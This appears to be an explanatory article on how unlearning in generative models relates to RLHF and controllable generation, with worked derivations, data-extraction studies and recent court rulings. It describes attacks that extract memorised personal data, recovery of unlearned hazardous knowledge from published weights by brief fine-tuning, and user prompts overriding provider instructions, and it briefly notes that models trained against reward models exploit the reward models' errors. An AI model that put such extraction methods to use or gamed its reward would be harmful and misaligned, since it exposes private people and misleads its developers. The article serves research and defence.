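# How unlearning in generative models relates to human-feedback training and controllable generation

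## Three ways to stop a trained generator from producing something

A generative model, or generator, learns from a large collection of text or images to produce more of the same kind. Its developers choose the collection but cannot read all of it, so the model may reproduce material nobody wanted, such as a stranger's phone number or a racial slur. The direct remedy would be to train a new model on a cleaned collection, but for a large model this costs too much to repeat after every complaint. Developers therefore work on the model they already have. They can steer it while it runs, which is called controllable generation. They can train it further on people's judgements of better and worse outputs, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or they can try to make it forget the unwanted material, which is called machine unlearning.

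Suppose a company receives two complaints about its language-model chatbot. A private person has found that the chatbot, given her name, recites her biography, including where she lives, who employs her, and an illness she once had. Other users report that it insults people. The company wants to stop both. The biography came from a handful of web pages that someone could, at least in principle, list. Nobody could make such a list for the insults, because rude language appears throughout the training data, including in novels and court records that nobody would want to remove.

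### How training data comes back out

Mathematically, a generator is a conditional probability distribution, written p(y|x): the probability of the output y given the input x. For an image generator, x is usually a caption and y a picture. For a language model, x is the prompt and y the continuation, which the model builds one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole continuation is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

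$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens and y_{<t} stands for the tokens already written. Because the formula multiplies the token probabilities, small differences in them can greatly change the result. If each of the ten tokens in a street address has probability 0.9, the model writes the full address about one time in three. If each has probability 0.5, it does so about one time in a thousand. These figures assume that the program samples each token according to its probability. If it instead takes the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), it gives the same answer every time.

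Training sets the model's probabilities through exercises in predicting the next word. In an example from *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024), the model receives "My cat likes playing" and has to predict "with". Over billions of such exercises, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the correct next word more probable. This process teaches the model English grammar, and it also teaches the model the woman's employer if her employer is the next word on a page.

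In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call it memorisation when a model assigns unusually high probability to a particular training sequence, and extraction when someone prompts the model to reproduce that sequence. Researchers have extracted personal data for years. The attacks on OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered 46 passages containing people's names and 32 containing contact details, 16 of them for private individuals. Some of the recovered text had since disappeared from the web, leaving GPT-2 as the main place to find it.

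The attacks can be very simple. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were all empty. Its replies contained, on average over three runs, 374 different email addresses that occur in its training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from a public training corpus and gave models the text that came just before each one. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses far more often than phone numbers.

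A correct completion doesn't prove memorisation, since a good model can guess a predictable phrase it never saw. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare completions of training text with completions of similar text from after the model's training. On Wikipedia articles, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.5% of ten-token endings from its training data and 1.8% of endings it could not have seen. So the model could have guessed roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions without memorising them.

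A model can trouble the woman without reproducing her biography word for word. According to Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, a model holds statistical associations between a person, a property and a value (this woman, employer, that firm) rather than a document that someone could find and delete. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested such associations for ordinary residents of the European Union. GPT-4o produced 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. Of the participants, 72% wanted control over what a model associates with their name. Staufer and Morehouse note that GPT-4o may have inferred some of these features from the name alone, which makes it harder to say what forgetting the woman would mean.

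### Changing the input or the sampling

The company's quickest fix doesn't change the weights. It can start every conversation with an instruction to stay civil and not discuss private people. This instruction is a conditioning signal, which is anything someone adds to the input or sampling procedure to steer the output. Another is a control token, a special marker that always came before polite text during training, so polite text now tends to follow it. A classifier can also steer the output by scoring possible continuations as the model writes and lowering the probability of those that look like insults. In symbols, the company replaces p(y|x) with p(y|x,c), where c is the signal.

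An instruction requires only access to the input. A classifier requires labelled examples of insults and, if it acts on each token, access to the model's token probabilities. A control token requires labels on training text. Each of these signals changes the outputs only while it is in place and effective. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that a user's own instructions can sometimes override the provider's hidden ones, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the signal.

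### Training on human comparisons

RLHF does change the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people several answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements as a score. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A useful comparison would pair an insulting reply with a civil one, or a recital of the biography with a polite refusal. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

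The third step has a known weakness. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a language model trained hard against it may find answers that exploit its errors. For this reason, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood after the first step:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

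Here θ stands for the weights, r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and β sets how much the penalty counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take a prompt to which the chatbot gives only two kinds of answer, insulting and civil. The reference model insults with probability 0.2. After tuning, the probability is 0.02. With natural logarithms the divergence of the tuned model from the reference is

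$$0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.2} + 0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.8} \approx -0.046 + 0.199 = 0.153$$

If a civil answer scores 1 and an insult scores 0, tuning has raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.98. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.153, which leaves the tuned model with 0.827, still above the untuned reference model's 0.80. With β = 2, the penalty doubles to about 0.31, and the tuned model falls below the reference model, to about 0.67.

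The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The same pair gives about 0.298 when measured from the reference to the tuned model. If tuning reduces the probability of insults to zero, the divergence is 0.223 in the order that RLHF uses and infinite in the opposite order. The penalty in RLHF thus allows a model to drop an output entirely, and its size depends on how common the output was. If the reference model had recited the biography in nine of ten answers to a question about the woman, dropping it would give a divergence of 2.3. But RLHF learns from the prompts that developers supply. If none of them mentions her, no comparison directly concerns her biography, and any change to it is a side effect.

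RLHF requires comparisons, access to the weights and a lot of computing. It gives the company a model whose answers score better with the reward model on prompts like those in training. Lambert describes RLHF today as one part of a longer sequence of training stages, and says it contributes mainly to style. This suggests RLHF could help with the insults, but it is less promising for the woman's complaint, which is about information the model has learned.

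### Aiming at a model that never saw the data

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about the misuse of the word "unlearning", sets out the classical definition, which starts from the training data D. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence must be removed, and the retain set R is the rest. Unlearning is judged against retraining, which means training a new model from scratch on R alone. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different weights, so exact unlearning has to produce the same distribution over models as retraining does. Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be within some chosen distance of each other, in weights or in behaviour.

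To attempt unlearning, the company needs access to the weights, the pages about the woman, and usually some sample of what the model should keep. Nobody has to write a better answer for the model to learn. The model should end up as if it had never read those pages, which is a strong requirement, but it doesn't have to refuse every question about her. A model retrained without the pages might still guess her gender or native language from her name, and Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every such question also differs from the retrained one. The company will seldom have a retrained model to compare with, because it chose unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining.

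The definition fits the insults badly because nobody can say which documents belong in F. In *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by redefining a generator's forget set as a set of outputs the model should not produce under any prompt. These outputs can be collected from users' complaints and deliberate attempts to provoke the model, and they need not have occurred in the training data. Liu and colleagues then judge the changed model by whether it avoids the unwanted outputs that did occur there (accuracy), avoids similar ones that did not (generalizability), and otherwise answers as before (locality).

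The redefinition extends unlearning to insults, including ones that were never in the training data. Those can't be removed from the data, so a retrained model no longer defines success. Someone has to decide which outputs count as insulting, and Yoon and colleagues would call that a policy about behaviour. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a specified set of data.

### How the three relate

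RLHF trains the model towards a standard of good answers. Unlearning removes something without specifying what should replace it. Controllable generation constrains what the model expresses while it writes. If annotators preferred polite refusals, a chatbot trained with RLHF would probably decline politely when asked about the woman. After unlearning, it might say that it doesn't know her, or it might invent a different life for her. Staufer and Morehouse warn that fabricated details about a person can also do harm. Developers can combine the approaches, for instance by removing the biography through unlearning and then training the model to answer such questions gracefully.

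Surveys of unlearning for generative models have spent a few paragraphs at most on these relations. Liu and colleagues give RLHF one paragraph, mostly about cost, and have no similar paragraph on controllable generation. They argue that RLHF needs professional annotators and hours or days of computing, whereas unlearning needs only negative examples, which are cheaper to collect, and about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. They add that data gathered for RLHF can help with unlearning. The cost argument is somewhat dated, since developers now use AI models for part of the judging, as Lambert describes. It also compares the costs of two methods that may not achieve the same result.

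Researchers disagree about which methods count as unlearning. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues include RLHF and changes to a model's input and output. Yoon and colleagues exclude all of these. They argue that a model trained through DPO to prefer "I don't know" has learned to abstain, and that a filter leaves the learned information in place. The disagreement reflects a difference in aims. *SoK* (2025) distinguishes removal, which gets rid of the knowledge, from suppression, which accepts that the knowledge stays and restricts the output.

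From outside, removing information from a model and suppressing its output can look the same. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, brought back supposedly forgotten information. Cooper and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta that had not undergone unlearning. They found that a 50-token passage from a book can have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ and still count as memorised, because comparable text from outside the training data scores even lower. Such a passage has almost no chance of being sampled, yet the weights carry a trace of it. The company can count how often its chatbot insults people or recites the biography, and both counts may fall close to zero after a round of preference-tuning, but the model may still hold as much information about the woman as it did before.

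## Deciding what has to go and what would count as gone

Before the company picks a method, it has to decide what to remove from its chatbot: the influence of particular training documents, a body of knowledge, a concept or style, or a behaviour. Researchers usually describe the target with a forget set, which suits particular documents well but the other targets badly.

### Why a list of pages is not enough

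If the company wants to remove the influence of certain web pages about the woman, a list of those pages fully specifies what has to go. But she complained about facts: her address, employer and illness. An unlisted news article may also mention her illness, and the listed pages may describe her employer's business, which the chatbot should still be able to discuss.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. Suppose developers delete every document about one woman and retrain the model, but keep the records of similar people. If a user then types in the woman's address and a few other details, the model can still reveal her illness by inferring it from what it learned about the others.

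The same problem arises with concepts and styles in image generators. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but they do include people's own photographs, some of which show Mickey Mouse. The model produces a recognisable likeness when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". Its developers could also delete those photographs, then images of other cartoon mice, then images of rodents in general, but each step would remove more material that nobody objected to.

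Insulting people is a behaviour, and whether a chatbot has done it depends on the request as well as the answer. "You are an idiot" is an insult if the chatbot says it to a user, but a correct answer if the user asked it to translate a line from a play. A forget set of rude sentences can't capture this difference because it leaves out the requests.

*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds another kind of target, the relation between two things. This suits the woman's complaint, because the company wants the chatbot to stop linking her to her illness but keep answering questions about the illness. Feng and colleagues treat a typical privacy request as a bundle of memorised texts, an identity and private relations, and suggest scoring it by its worst part or by a weighted average. If the chatbot never recites the pages but reveals the illness in a fifth of its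 answers to suitable questions, the worst-part score is 0.2. An equal average over the three parts could be as low as 0.07.

### Writing the request down

Feng and colleagues define a three-part "target event" instead of a list. The query scope is the set of inputs for which the unwanted content might appear. The presence criterion, h(x,y), scores from 0 to 1 the extent to which the answer y to input x contains that content. The preservation scope is the set of inputs on which the model should behave as before.

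The query scope starts from a distribution Π of ordinary questions about the target. It then adds transformed versions, such as paraphrases, translations and attempts to trick the model. Together these form a set of distributions, 𝒬. For a changed model p, the expected target risk is the average score on ordinary questions, and the worst-case risk is the highest average over any distribution in the set:

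$$R(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{worst}}(p)=\sup_{\Pi'\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]$$

Let h be 1 if an answer reveals the woman's address, employer or illness, and 0 otherwise. Suppose direct questions about her reveal one of these facts in 1% of answers, the same questions in Portuguese in 4%, and reversed questions, such as which employee of the firm had the illness, in 30%. The expected risk is 0.01 and the worst-case risk is 0.30. The worst-case figure depends on which kinds of question the company thought to include. Without reversed questions, the company would have measured it as 0.04.

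The preservation scope needs similar care. Suppose one ordinary query in a thousand concerns the woman's employer or people who share her name. A chatbot that fails on all of these loses only a tenth of a percentage point of average accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore measure the change twice, once over ordinary queries and once over queries close to the target. The whole task then becomes

$$\min_{p}\; D(p,p_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,B(p,p_{\text{ref}})+\mu\,C(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\text{worst}}(p)\le\epsilon$$

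Here D is the distance from the reference model on ordinary queries, B is the distance on queries near the target, and C is the cost of the method. λ and μ weight B and C, ε is the risk the company will tolerate, and p ranges over the models the chosen method can produce.

The formula applies equally well to insults and biographies. But it constrains only outputs, so a perfect filter would satisfy it without changing the model's weights. Feng and colleagues accept this, but ask people not to call such a filter removal unless attempts to recover the content have failed.

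### Three standards for success

The least demanding standard is rarity, which means that the model seldom produces the unwanted output. In the notation above, the worst-case risk stays below ε. Suppression can meet this standard.

The stricter retraining standard applies the classical definition of unlearning to outputs, so the changed model should answer as a model retrained without the removed data would. This standard is difficult to meet because a model can avoid answering in a way that shows it recognises the question.

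*SoK* describes an experiment of this kind with questions about invented authors. Researchers made a model forget some of these authors using gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable. They then compared the model's internal representations of questions about authors it was meant to forget, authors it was meant to keep, and authors it had never seen. Questions about kept and never-seen authors stayed close together, while those about forgotten authors moved far away. If the model had really lost the information about the forgotten authors, it should have represented them like the never-seen ones. The model also did worse on an ordinary question when the researchers put it next to a question about a forgotten author. *SoK* concludes that the model had learned to treat the forgotten material as a signal to answer as if it lacked the information.

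Meeting the retraining standard doesn't guarantee that the unwanted output will be rare. CommonCanvas was never trained on the unlicensed drawings and still draws Mickey Mouse, and a chatbot retrained without the woman's pages might still guess her illness. The retraining standard is stricter about traces of the deleted data, but it may protect her less than a standard that requires the output to be rare.

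The relearning standard is the most demanding. It requires that the unlearned model relearn the content no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. This addresses information that stays in the weights without affecting ordinary answers. In a relearning test, researchers train both models briefly and compare their progress. They need the comparison because any capable model will learn the woman's employer if trained on the right page.

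Without such a comparison, a strong attack can wrongly suggest that a model still holds the content. *SoK* discusses attacks that recovered supposedly forgotten content by adjusting the numerical vectors a model receives in place of words. Later work found that these attacks could also make a model produce text it had never seen, because the attack itself supplied the information.

### What the law and the risks require

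For the insults, making them rare is probably enough, as long as the company measures the worst case and keeps control of the weights. An insult does harm when someone reads it, and the chatbot has good uses for knowing what insults are, such as helping to moderate a forum. Feng and colleagues warn that a model can lower its toxicity score by refusing too much, so the tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about slurs in a novel.

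The woman also has a legal claim. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that their personal data be erased, for instance if they withdraw consent or the data was processed unlawfully. There are exceptions, including some for the public interest. According to Bogen and colleagues, lawyers still disagree about how Article 17 applies to trained models. They point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required a remedy similar to suppression. Google had to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

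The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", so they may test a public model harder than one that only employees can reach. The EDPB adds that measures aimed at outputs may make leaks through queries less likely without affecting direct extraction. A filter therefore can't make the model anonymous if the woman's data can be extracted from the weights.

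A model that isn't anonymous may still be lawful. A company can argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the effects on the people concerned. The EDPB lists measures that may help this argument, including output filters and later training that attempts "to remove or suppress personal data". If a company trained its model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. In the woman's case, rarity may help the company justify keeping the model in use. To claim that the model no longer contains her data, the company would also have to test the model against attacks on its weights. The EDPB doesn't require a relearning test, and it cautions that resisting known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

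Two courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model's weights can hold a copy of a copyrighted work. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that simple queries made the chatbot reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word. The court largely sided with GEMA. It found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models and, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court counted both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions. The court also held that the EU's exception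 for text and data mining covers assembling the training data but not training the model.

Days earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because its weights did not store or reproduce the copyrighted works. The two courts applied different laws to different facts, and in the Munich case the lyrics had come out almost verbatim. The rulings might therefore be compatible if the test is whether a model memorised a particular work.

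Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter would keep the copy out of the model's answers but leave it in the weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that removing data from a trained model is hard, but still made providers responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm expects this to require filters and other restrictions on output, along with licences or retraining for future versions. Under the London court's reasoning, the weights of a model like Stable Diffusion need no remedy, and only infringing outputs would have to be prevented.

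Neither ruling settled the question. The case summary lists the Munich case as pending at the Higher Regional Court, and Getty obtained permission to appeal in London. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception for data mining by treating an accidental by-product of training as copying.

A retrained model may also be poor evidence in a copyright dispute. Bogen and colleagues reject an argument a developer might make, that the claimant's work did not influence the output because a second model trained without the work produces something similar. Other copies or imitations of the work may remain in the second model's training data. A different output is also weak evidence that the work had an influence, since training twice on the same data can give models that answer differently.

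### Dangerous knowledge in models that anyone can download

Suppression is weakest when the unwanted content is dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and the developer publishes the weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can filter questions and answers and cut off a user who keeps trying to get the information, but it has no such control over people who run published weights themselves.

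The downloader can also train the model further. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite experiments in which unlearned models quickly recovered hazardous knowledge, sometimes after training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text. Barez and colleagues found that methods designed to withstand such training come with large losses in efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks. For published weights, low risk scores on prompts are weak evidence of removal, so the relearning standard is the relevant one.

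Even a model that met this standard might not be safe. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that lost a particular recipe could still work out another from ordinary chemistry. To prevent this, developers might have to remove the chemistry too, including what a student or a safety inspector needs. Users can also paste the missing information into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it. Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data doesn't solve this problem either. Barez and colleagues therefore consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because its target is specific, identifiable data.

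### Is removal necessary?

*SoK* accepts that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, provided the model doesn't reproduce the unwanted content in expected use. Bogen and colleagues go further. They think suppression is often what the people concerned really want, and suggest that researchers who hope to influence policy concentrate on it. They doubt that unlearning methods will improve much soon, and propose that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results.

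The case for removal is partly legal. If a statute requires a developer to delete training data, hiding the outputs doesn't comply, as Bogen and colleagues acknowledge. They add that removal may be necessary when the training data contain illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. *SoK* also makes a scientific case, arguing that research on removal could show how models store knowledge. It argues that removal should remain a central goal even though no current theory guarantees that any method achieves it in a large language model.

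The argument for suppression is strongest when one company runs the model and the harm comes from its answers, as with the insults. It depends on "expected use". A company can reasonably predict how people will use a chatbot on its own servers, and can respond when they find a way around its filters. Once it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, it can do neither. Anyone who wanted the woman's biography might then be able to recover it with a short training run.

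## The formula that conditioning, RLHF and unlearning share

Controllable generation, RLHF and unlearning can all start from the same reference model and change how probable its answers are. One short formula describes the result of all three in their idealised form. The company can use it to calculate how rarely the chatbot will produce the woman's biography under a given reward, and how the probabilities of its other answers about her will change.

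### Finding the best distribution

For a single prompt x, RLHF maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The derivation below follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who build on earlier work and write π where the formulas here have p. It lets p be any distribution over answers, whether or not a neural network could produce it. The first step combines the two sums and takes out a factor of −β:

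$$J(p)=-\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

$$J(p)=-\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

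$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(p)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*. So p\* is the unique best distribution. Each answer's probability under p\* is its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change p\*, because the constant cancels in the rescaling.

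A large β keeps p\* close to the reference model, and a small β concentrates it on the answers with the highest reward. With no penalty, the best model would produce only the top-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

### Conditioning is a special case

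Suppose the company has a classifier that estimates p(c|x,y), the probability that answer y to prompt x has attribute c, such as being civil. It uses the logarithm of this probability as the reward and sets β to 1. The exponential cancels the logarithm, and the formula becomes

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y')}=p(y\mid x,c)$$

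This is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the classifier's probability that an answer is civil as the likelihood. The result is the distribution of the reference model's answers given that they are civil. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With that reward, perfect RLHF and perfect steering by the same classifier would give the company the same chatbot.

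People who steer a generator often want a stronger effect than Bayes' rule gives, so they raise the classifier's term to a power γ, the guidance strength. Since p(c|x,y)^γ equals exp(γ log p(c|x,y)), this is the same formula with β = 1/γ. If the classifier gives one answer a 0.9 probability of being civil and another 0.3, conditioning with γ = 1 triples the odds of the first answer over the second. With γ = 4, or β = 0.25, it multiplies them by 81. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) gives guidance for image generators the same exponential form, and *Euphonium* (2026) uses it to steer video.

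*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) derives the formula by finding the distribution that meets a stated requirement with the least KL divergence from the reference model. The requirement can apply to every text (all must be about sports) or to the whole collection (half must mention a female character). If every text must pass a yes-or-no test, the solution keeps only the texts that pass and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. For a requirement on the collection, the solution multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(λφ) and rescales, where φ is 1 for texts with the feature and 0 for the rest, and λ is chosen to give the required share. This is the RLHF formula with λφ in place of r/β. With this method developers choose the share and compute λ, whereas in RLHF they choose the reward and β, and the share depends on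 those choices.

### Unlearning as a negative reward

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had already combined a reward, a control token and a KL penalty in one algorithm and called the result unlearning. In its simplest form, the idea needs only a reward of −1 for forbidden answers and 0 for all others. If forbidden answers have total probability F under the reference model, then under p\* they have

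$$F^*=\frac{F\,e^{-1/\beta}}{1-F+F\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

In other words, tuning multiplies the odds of a forbidden answer by e^(−1/β).

Suppose a user asks the chatbot where the woman works. The reference model names her employer, which it memorised from the web pages, with probability 0.60. It gives a related answer, naming only her profession, with probability 0.10. The remaining 0.30 covers all other answers, such as wrong guesses and admissions that it doesn't know. Only the memorised answer gets the reward of −1.

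| Answer | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised (her employer) | 0.60 | 0.169 | 0.000068 |
| Related (her profession) | 0.10 | 0.208 | 0.250 |
| Other | 0.30 | 0.623 | 0.750 |

For β = 0.5, multiplying the memorised answer's 0.60 by e⁻² gives about 0.081. The three numbers now add up to 0.481, and dividing each by that sum gives the column in the table. In their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. β affects the result only through r/β, so doubling the punishment has the same effect as halving β.

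With β = 0.5, the optimal model still names the employer in one answer out of six. This distribution, shown in the table, scores −0.37 on the objective, compared with −0.60 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.46 for never naming the employer. Reducing the name's probability from one in six to zero would increase the reward by 0.17 but the penalty by 0.26.

The formula also solves a simple version of Feng and colleagues' task, which is to stay close to the reference model while keeping the risk of unwanted content below ε. For one prompt, with KL divergence as the distance and no terms for neighbouring queries or cost, the solution is again p\*, and ε determines β. To lower the probability of the memorised answer from 0.60 to 0.01, the company needs a β of about 0.2.

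### From the optimum to DPO

People who compare answers don't supply rewards, only choices. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two by assuming that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. RLHF estimates r from such choices and then searches for p\*. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut by solving the formula for the reward instead:

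$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is expensive to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only the two models' probabilities for the two answers. DPO puts the model in training, p_θ, in place of p\*, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

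$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. Keeping only the rejected answer turns the loss into NPO, an unlearning method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024).

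In the three-answer example, the memorised answer has a reward of −1, which is 1 lower than the related answer's. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, this gap corresponds to annotators rejecting the memorised answer in about 73% of comparisons with the related one. If they rejected it 99% of the time, the gap would be about 4.6, and with β = 0.5 the memorised answer's probability would fall to about 0.00015.

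If annotators always reject an answer, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that this can easily happen with limited data, because each pair of answers often has only one recorded choice. The trained model then overfits regardless of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes identity policy optimisation (IPO), which addresses this by replacing the DPO loss with a squared loss that discourages large departures from the reference model. The DPO loss contains only the answers in the pairs, so it gives no direct control over where the rejected answer's lost probability goes, which limits how useful the overfitting is for removing an answer.

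RLHF in practice also departs from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading describes the result that training converges toward, and that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The formula gives the ideal result for a given reward, and an actual model may hide a particular answer better or worse than that.

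### A rare answer can still appear

The exponential of a finite number is always positive. Any answer that is possible under the reference model therefore remains possible under p\*, however large the punishment. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a version of this result and treats it as an advantage, because it stops a model from collapsing onto a few outputs. For the woman it is a drawback. With β = 0.1, the chatbot names her employer about once in 15,000 answers. A script that asks the question 10,000 times will see the employer's name at least once with probability

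$$1-(1-0.000068)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.49$$

A test that checks only the most likely answer misses much larger leaks. With β = 0.5, the related answer is already more likely than the memorised one, so the model would never name the employer under greedy decoding but would still name it in one out of six sampled answers.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in unlearned models. They sampled many answers to each question and scored the one that revealed the most. On three standard benchmarks, almost every existing method leaked more as the number of samples grew, including methods that looked successful under greedy decoding. They suggest that sampling sometimes picks a first sensitive token that greedy decoding would avoid, and that the model then completes the rest with high confidence.

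One of their examples also shows that a single leak among many samples doesn't prove that a model has kept the information. They asked which bus number would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Models that had unlearned the news story gave irrelevant answers under greedy decoding but produced the right number, 669, in the worst of 64 samples. So did a model retrained without the story. The test should therefore compare how often the unlearned and retrained models produce the right answer.

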